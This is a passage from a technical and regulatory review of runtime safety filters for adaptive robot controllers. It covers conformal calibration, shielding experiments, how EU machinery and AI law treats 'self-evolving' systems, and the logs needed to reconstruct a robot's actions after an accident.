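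The share of unsafe states that the filter recognizes depends heavily on the threshold for disagreement. In a test with the simulated car, the filter recognized 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold and 43% at a threshold 0.3 higher.

### Conformal prediction

UNISafe calibrates its threshold with conformal prediction, which turns a list of past errors into a limit for the next one. Suppose a filter has recorded 100 prediction errors and needs a limit that the next error will exceed at most 2% of the time. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes number

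q = ⌈(100 + 1) × (1 − 0.02)⌉ = 99

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error has an equal chance of taking any of the 101 ranks. It exceeds the 99th smallest old error only if it takes one of the top two ranks, which has a probability of 2/101, or just under 2%.

The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the errors must be exchangeable. Strapping a load onto the robot breaks this condition because the errors will tend to be larger afterward.

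UNISafe guarantees a limit on how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not on how often it misses a hazard. Seo and colleagues say that the complete filter has no formal guarantee of preventing failures, and that it assumes no unknown disturbances appear during use.

### Measuring how wrong the world model is

Networks trained on the same recordings can agree with each other and all be wrong. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that in a driving simulator, using disagreement between networks to detect obstacles gave an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

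Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare predictions with what the robot then observes. At each step, the world model predicts a latent ẑ. An encoder then infers the latent z from the new camera images and the prediction, and the error is the distance ‖z − ẑ‖. For the next action, the filter searches all latents within a radius of the new prediction and uses the lowest value it finds:

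V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

When recent predictions have been accurate, the radius q is small and V̄ is close to V. Larger errors increase q and widen the search, so the backup policy takes over earlier. The search uses gradient steps on the latent and does not change any weights.

An adaptive form of conformal prediction sets q. It keeps a running number α, the share of past errors that the radius may leave out, and updates it after every step:

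α ← α + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

The miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α by 0.04, which enlarges the next radius, and any other step raises α by 0.01. One miss therefore balances four other steps, so over a long run about 20% of errors exceed the uncapped radius, even if the physics changes. The cap q_max comes from calibration recordings made beforehand. The radius starts at this cap because the filter has not yet measured any errors.

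Cao and Bansal prove a limit for the capped radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of errors outside it over T steps is at most

0.2 + α_traj + 17/T

In their simulated arm test, α_cal was 0.05 and α_traj was 0.1, so over 100 steps the limit is 47%, with 95% probability. On the real arm, both were 0.25, so over ten seconds (150 steps) the limit is 56%, with only 75% probability. The theorem also doesn't restrict when the misses occur, so all of them could come while the arm is next to the vase. It limits prediction errors, not accidents, and it assumes the new run resembles the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can violate that assumption.

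### A slippery car and a vase

The first test used a simulated car with a world model trained on 1,500 normal drives. A new slippery zone made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle. The other filters let the car crash. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed below the threshold until the collision. ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold when its value estimates are inconsistent, also reacted too late. Its estimates came from the same wrong world model, so they could be consistent and still wrong.

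This is a single illustrated case, and it doesn't give a collision rate. The larger simulated test used an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 runs, of which 1,286 were failures. They first tested the filters with the world model's natural errors, then made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or feeding it camera images two or four steps old.

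With natural errors, the proposed filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. With the added errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often left the task unfinished. Its networks disagreed so often that the backup policy kept taking over, and the arm stalled.

Cao and Bansal's filter doesn't avoid states just because they are unfamiliar. Once the backup policy had moved the arm away from the vase, the value rose and the original policy took over again. More of their runs also went unfinished under the added errors, partly because the original policy hadn't been trained to resume after an interruption.

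On a real arm, the task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers tested four filters under three conditions, replaying commands from 20 failed and 20 successful recordings for each combination, or 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the recording jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, but LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few. When the camera images were ten steps old (two thirds of a second), the best of the other three filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

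A replay doesn't respond to the filter's interventions, so UNISafe couldn't stall here as it did in simulation. The arm tests caused errors in the world model mainly through stale images, altered time steps and unusual commands. None of them added a payload or weakened a motor, which leaves the slippery car as the only direct test of changed physics.

### A shield that infers hidden physics

Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, do vary the physics, though only in simulation. Their filter, which they call a shield, predicts the next state s′ as a weighted sum of fixed networks:

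s′ ≈ b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The networks g stay fixed after training. While the robot runs, least squares fits the coefficients b to its recent motion. The policy also receives b as its latent input.

If the robot is far enough from every hazard, the policy acts unchecked. Otherwise, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and scores each one:

score = predicted distance to the nearest hazard − safe distance − 2Γ

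Γ is the conformal limit on the prediction error. The shield subtracts it twice when computing the score because the predicted positions of the robot and the hazard could each be off by that much. With a predicted distance of 0.50 metres, a safe distance of 0.30 and Γ at 0.08, the score is 0.04 and the shield accepts the action. If Γ rises to 0.12, the score is −0.04 and the shield rejects the action. If it rejects every candidate, it executes the one with the highest score. It has no separate backup policy and doesn't stop the robot.

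Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a safety violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that an error exceeds Γ, and ε is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. With their δ of 2%, the limit is 20 violations per 1,000 steps if every step has an action that passes, and 118 if 10% of steps have none.

The proof assumes that errors exceed Γ at the stated rate, that the distance to hazards changes smoothly, and that the robot's state includes the hazards' positions. The first version of the paper also assumes that the hidden physics stay constant throughout each episode, which would be false if a sandbag landed on a walking robot. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield in that version collects errors and applies no conformal margin, so it is least cautious at the start, when Cao and Bansal's filter is most cautious.

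The next table shows the percentage of steps with a violation near the end of training. The "Shielded" method includes a safety bonus in the training objective, and its shield compares ten candidates. RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian are standard safe reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Robot and task | RCPO | RCPO, shielded | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.35 | 2.86 |
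| Point, press a button | 1.69 | 1.98 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| Point, push an object | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Point, drive in a circle | 2.47 | 2.16 | 13.38 | 2.42 |
| Car, reach a goal | 2.23 | 1.84 | 3.36 | 3.79 |
| Car, press a button | 1.89 | 1.92 | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| Car, push an object | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Car, drive in a circle | 1.58 | 1.44 | 2.57 | 1.01 |

With RCPO, violations fell in four tasks and rose in four. With PPO-Lagrangian, they fell in seven, but substantially only in the circle tasks. The comparison puts the shield at a disadvantage because the unshielded algorithms received the true physical parameters. Even so, seven of the 16 shielded rates are above 2%, so δ did not act as an upper limit in practice. Comparing up to 50 candidates didn't reliably help either. Kwon and colleagues explain that large prediction errors can make the scores misleading even within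 the conformal limit.

They also tested physical parameters outside the training range, with extra obstacles in most tasks. They report that in these tests the shielded policy had few violations and good rewards, while the safest competing methods had lower rewards. The shield was active on 7–29% of steps and increased computing time per episode by 5–45%.

### When the filter and the adapter share an estimate

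With this shield, an error in b causes errors in both the policy and the check on it. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second crosses from a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 onto one with 0.1. Its shortest stopping distance rises from about 0.10 to 0.51 metres. If b still describes the old floor, the policy brakes too late and the shield wrongly predicts that the robot will stop in time.

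The conformal margin gives some protection because it grows when predictions become less accurate. But a robot rolling at a steady speed learns little about friction until it brakes, so the margin may grow too late. BAS, the obstacle-avoiding system of Zhong and colleagues, collided in every run when given random estimates, despite its safety network.

Cao and Bansal's filter uses the gap between prediction and observation as evidence, so it doesn't depend on an adapter's latent, but its value function still comes from the faulty world model. Although the search allows for an error in the next state, each state's value is calculated as if the backup policy will work from then on as it did in that model. If a motor is weak, a retreat that the filter relies on may be too slow.

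The filter also has to check the final command, after RoboAda has corrected it, because RoboAda can multiply a command by up to about 3.3. A filter placed before RoboAda would approve one command while the arm executed another. If the backup policy's commands bypass the correction, they reach a weakened arm at their original strength.

### Whether a filter can replace offline review

A filter can catch an unsafe action that no reviewer foresaw, but only if someone has defined the harm. The vase filter learned from recordings of toppled vases, so its margin doesn't account for a person's hand. A large prediction error makes the filter more cautious only about the failures it can already detect. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that calibrating probabilities can't correct for missing variables or a wrong model structure. It proposes checking at runtime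 whether a filter's assumptions still hold, and having the robot gather more information or decline to act when they don't.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise treats accurate predictions alone as not enough to support a safety claim. A reviewer needs evidence about every step from a wrong prediction to the backup policy preventing harm. For a robot that carries loads, this means testing the backup policy from awkward starting positions with the load attached, because a test on the nominal robot would not cover those conditions.

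A robot can use such a filter only if the filter finishes its calculations before the next action is due. Cao and Bansal's method takes about 40 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, compared with 17–18 for competing methods. Their arm acts 15 times a second, which leaves 67 milliseconds per step, but a walking policy that acts 50 times a second has only 20. The filter also becomes more cautious only after at least one bad prediction, so it can't respond in time to a fault whose first effect is an accident.

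Stalling is usually a better error for an arm than breaking a vase, because the arm can resume the task later. A two-legged robot can't freeze in mid-stride, so its backup policy has to keep it balanced under the same changed physics. Frequent stalls also give an operator a reason to lower δ, and editing that one number changes the risk, as it does with SCARED's cost budget.

The filter therefore needs its own offline review, covering its list of failures, calibration recordings, thresholds and backup policy. Kwon and colleagues recommend treating a shield as one layer of protection and reporting how often it activates, because people may trust its guarantees beyond the conditions they cover. Like SCARED's log of costs, a log of interventions omits hazards the system missed, so an inspector would again need separate accident records.

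Some filters leave much less to learn at runtime. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield with rules that engineers prove safe before deployment. The running system only infers bounds on named parameters, and it must keep the total chance of a wrong bound within a set limit, such as one in a million. The learned component may suggest which measurements to use based on their availability but not their values, so it can't select only the favourable ones. A reviewer can check those rules in advance, as long as engineers can write a model of the robot that is correct except for the values of the parameters. Such a model is much harder to write for an arm that has to recognize a tilting vase from camera images.

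## How regulation treats a machine that changes its behaviour in use

Before a robot goes on sale in the European Union, someone has to assess its safety. Whether the manufacturer may do this alone depends partly on whether a safety-related part of the robot has "self-evolving behaviour". EU law doesn't define this term, so it is unclear whether it covers a policy with frozen weights and a changing runtime state.

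### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must show that the machine meets the regulation's health and safety requirements.

For most machines, manufacturers carry out this conformity assessment themselves. For a few categories, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. These categories include safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and systems of the same kind built into a machine.

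A system therefore needs a notified body under these categories only if it uses machine learning, is self-evolving and ensures a safety function. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A safety filter clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether a walking policy does, because its main purpose is to move the robot. But the law also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over in use, so a manufacturer that relies on an adapter to keep a loaded robot upright is arguably using it as a protective measure.

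The manufacturer can choose to have a notified body examine a representative model, approve the manufacturer's quality system or verify each unit. The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery state that a certificate for an examined model lasts at most five years. They also advise notified bodies to assess only the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine. That boundary would be hard to draw for the shield of Kwon, Topcu and colleagues, which uses the same estimate of the physics as the policy it checks.

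A filter may still need outside assessment even if frozen weights don't count as self-evolving. It could be classed as a "logic unit to ensure safety functions", which manufacturers may assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the requirements on AI.

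### Rules for the machine in use

Some requirements apply to every control system, whether or not it evolves. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. This appears to rule out designs that let an operator raise SCARED's cost budget, or lower a filter's threshold, to a dangerous level. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard, which could include false sensor readings.

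Further requirements apply to control systems with self-evolving "behaviour or logic" that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. This wording doesn't mention machine learning or safety functions, so it could apply to a walking policy that doesn't need assessment by a notified body. For a humanoid, the movement space would have to include room for recovery steps, such as those the G1 took when someone pushed it. Another difficulty is that users often decide what a robot does and where, and both change frequently, as Tobias Mahler, a law professor at the University of Oslo, notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024).

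The Machinery Regulation also requires two kinds of log. The first covers interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and must be available for five years after each upload. A new latent is not an upload, so it would not appear in this log. The second records data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and must be kept for one year. If the walking policy doesn't ensure a safety function, neither rule clearly requires a log of its latent.

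The risk assessment must cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale. For RMA, that would mean assessing the payloads, floors and motor faults the robot is meant to adapt to.

### The AI Act and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (European Union, 2024). Adaptiveness is optional, so a frozen policy can be an AI system whether or not it adapts.

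The Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems. AI in a machine is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component or the machine itself, and the law must require a third-party assessment. Mahler explains that the Machinery Regulation's category of self-evolving safety systems meets the second condition. The undefined term "self-evolving" therefore affects classification under both laws.

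The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. A change made after sale is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. For example, a provider could document that a correction may multiply commands by a factor between 1 and 2, and state the expected effect on performance.

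The Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" more narrowly. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Adaptation the manufacturer built in will therefore rarely qualify. An operator who adds a second model to a frozen policy, as in the work of Hossain and colleagues, could be making a substantial modification and would then have to carry out a new conformity assessment.

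Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn have an added duty to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A robot that limps records its own limping, and that record influences how it moves next. Whether the limping counts as a biased output is open to interpretation.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Nobody can review RMA's 100 actions a second, so human oversight would mostly consist of deciding where the robot works and when to stop it. Stopping a two-legged robot is also difficult, because it falls if it loses power mid-stride. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger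 protective movements. One such movement could be a controlled crouch, but this requires a working controller.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended the direct application of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules to machinery. It requires the European Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead.

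| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses listed by purpose |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in other products, and the latest date for the new machinery requirements |

For up to 18 months, a new robot may therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour but not the additional AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect of the change depends on the content of the Commission's new rules.

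The Omnibus requires those rules to reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, among others. They must also cover monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. But the list omits the AI Act's article on changes fixed in advance and its duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. Unless the Commission adds a similar provision, the treatment of planned adaptation in machinery will depend on the words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation's definition.

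### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

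The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts. The table illustrates them with two invented examples. The FDA does not regulate ordinary walking robots, so the last column is only an analogy.

| Part of the plan | Software that reads medical scans | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Add support for two more scanner models | Raise the payload limit from 6 to 10 kg |
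| Modification protocol | Collect scans, retrain, test against a fixed pass mark, then install | Retrain in simulation, test loads of 6, 8 and 10 kg, then install |
| Impact assessment | More patients served, but a risk of missed disease on the new scanners | Heavier loads carried, but a risk of falling near people |

The FDA approves both the permitted changes and the method for testing them. Its guidance also allows updates that software installs automatically, but they must follow the protocol.

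Such a plan suits Dai and colleagues' method, which retrains a policy between deployments. It could also suit BFM-Zero if every new latent had to pass a fixed set of simulated tests before the robot used it. The plan fits RMA less well, because RMA's latent changes about ten times a second, which leaves no time to test each new one.

For RMA, a regulator could approve a range of conditions and test the adapter across that range. The approval might cover payloads up to 6 kg on dry floors and require the robot to stop outside those conditions. A scale at the loading station would let the operator check the payload without relying on the adapter's estimate.

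### Aviation: models frozen at approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious about learning in operation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze at the time of approval. It does not cover adaptive and online learning, in which a system continues to learn during use. It also excludes reinforcement learning, so a policy trained like RMA's would be outside its scope even without an adapter. The guidance does not ban the systems it leaves out.

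A policy that adapts with fixed weights fits the description "frozen" but may also fit "adaptive". L1 adaptive control raises a different question because its rule comes from equations, without machine learning.

The Omnibus also amends EU aviation law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components. The amendment does not settle whether a model may learn in flight.

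### Do fixed weights make a system locked?

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. Whether a frozen policy is locked under this definition depends on what counts as its input.

Whether an RMA robot is locked depends on what counts as its input. If the input is the current sensor reading, the system is not locked, because loading the robot with a pack can change its action in a given posture. If the input is the last half second of motion, the system looks locked, because the same record always produces the same latent. LocoFormer would need a record of about 30 seconds to look locked.

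Treating a longer record as the input does not by itself determine whether a system is locked. A policy that updates its weights by a fixed rule is also a fixed function of its entire history, provided that the history includes its random numbers. If the entire history counted as input, even a system that continually retrains itself would be locked.

The best argument that frozen weights are enough to avoid the third-party assessment for self-evolving systems comes from the introduction to the Machinery Regulation, which exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving". A frozen policy's weights don't change after sale, and clearing its runtime state returns it to the condition in which reviewers tested it. Many ordinary controllers also keep a running estimate, and engineers don't normally describe a Kalman filter as evolving. On this reading, RMA's adaptation module is a trained sensor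 that estimates the robot's conditions, and a notified body could test it like any other sensor.

The opposing argument is that the phrase "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" refers to behaviour and doesn't mention weights. The exemption also covers only software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which poorly describes a policy that works out how to walk on an unfamiliar body. LocoFormer fell in its first attempts to walk on two legs and succeeded on its third attempt, which most people would call learning.

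Official guidance on the AI Act gives this argument some support. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system describe adaptiveness as a self-learning ability that lets a system's behaviour change in use, after which it may give different results for the same inputs. Although the guidelines do not cover the Machinery Regulation, Mahler considers self-learning under that regulation a form of the AI Act's adaptiveness. Mahler gives the example of a robot that learns from past encounters to avoid obstacles, but does not discuss whether its weights change.

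The certification company Intertek (2025) favours a broader reading, in which trained models count as self-evolving even if their learning stopped before deployment, because their behaviour is still hard to predict. Intertek concludes that most machine-learning components would then need to meet the stricter requirements. This reading would cover both RMA and LocoFormer wherever they ensure a safety function. But it makes the word "self-evolving" almost redundant, since the category already mentions machine learning. Intertek also sells assessment services, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading.

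The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation that may address the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the drafting group had not yet fully agreed on the chapter on AI-based safety functions. The Commission has confirmed that the guide will not be binding, so courts could still read the law differently.

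Until then, LocoFormer is probably best interpreted as at least partly self-evolving, because its behaviour can improve through its own failed attempts. RMA is harder to classify, because its latent follows present conditions and the influence of an earlier load disappears from its record after half a second. But the Machinery Regulation's reasons for requiring outside assessment, including opacity and dependence on data, also apply to RMA. A manufacturer that uses either method in a safety function would be wise to consult a notified body early.

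### Records needed to reconstruct an action

The next table lists the records an investigator would need to recompute a robot's action after an accident. The last column is an interpretation of the Machinery Regulation, which doesn't mention latents or policy memories.

| Record | What the investigator needs | Duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | The exact version of every network, adapter and filter | The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and log uploaded versions of safety software |
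| Runtime state | The latent, memory or fitted correction at the time of the action | For one year, if it is part of a safety system's decision data |
| Inputs | Timed sensor readings, past commands and any rewards or costs | The same |
| Resets | When the memory started, paused, cleared or reloaded | No explicit duty |
| Settings | Goals, budgets and thresholds, with who changed them | The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration |

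For RMA, the investigator needs the robot's state, its previous action and the latent that the policy was using. Recomputing that latent also requires the preceding half second of states and actions. The log must record precise times because RMA's two networks run without a shared clock, and pairing an action with the wrong latent would produce a different result.

About 30 seconds of earlier inputs might be enough to reconstruct one of LocoFormer's actions, as might a saved copy of its memory and all later inputs. The log must also show every reset and pause. If an operator cleared the memory ten seconds before a fall, an investigator who fed in the full 30 seconds would reconstruct an action the robot never took.

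The processor and numerical software may matter too, because small rounding differences can grow over many steps, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' tests. An investigator should therefore start each calculation from the logged state and compare the result with the logged command, instead of replaying a whole shift. The log should also include the final command after any correction or filter, since this is what the motors received.

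Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. RMA uses 30 state values and 12 joint targets 100 times a second, and eight latent values about ten times a second. At four bytes each, storing these values would take about 17 kilobytes a second, or roughly 180 gigabytes for a year of eight-hour days. Camera images would take far more space, so a robot that uses them might keep full recordings only around falls, collisions and filter interventions.

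Access may be a bigger problem than storage. A national authority can request source code or programming logic if it needs them to check compliance. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, and a list of weights doesn't meet that definition. The authority could instead rely on the manufacturer's general duty to supply all the information needed to demonstrate conformity.

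The two safety logs exist only to demonstrate conformity to an authority that makes a reasoned request, so these provisions give an operator or an injured worker no right to them. Mahler notes that other laws may require disclosure, for example in a liability dispute. An operator who wants to investigate its own accidents should use the purchase contract to secure access to the logs and to someone who can run the frozen policy.
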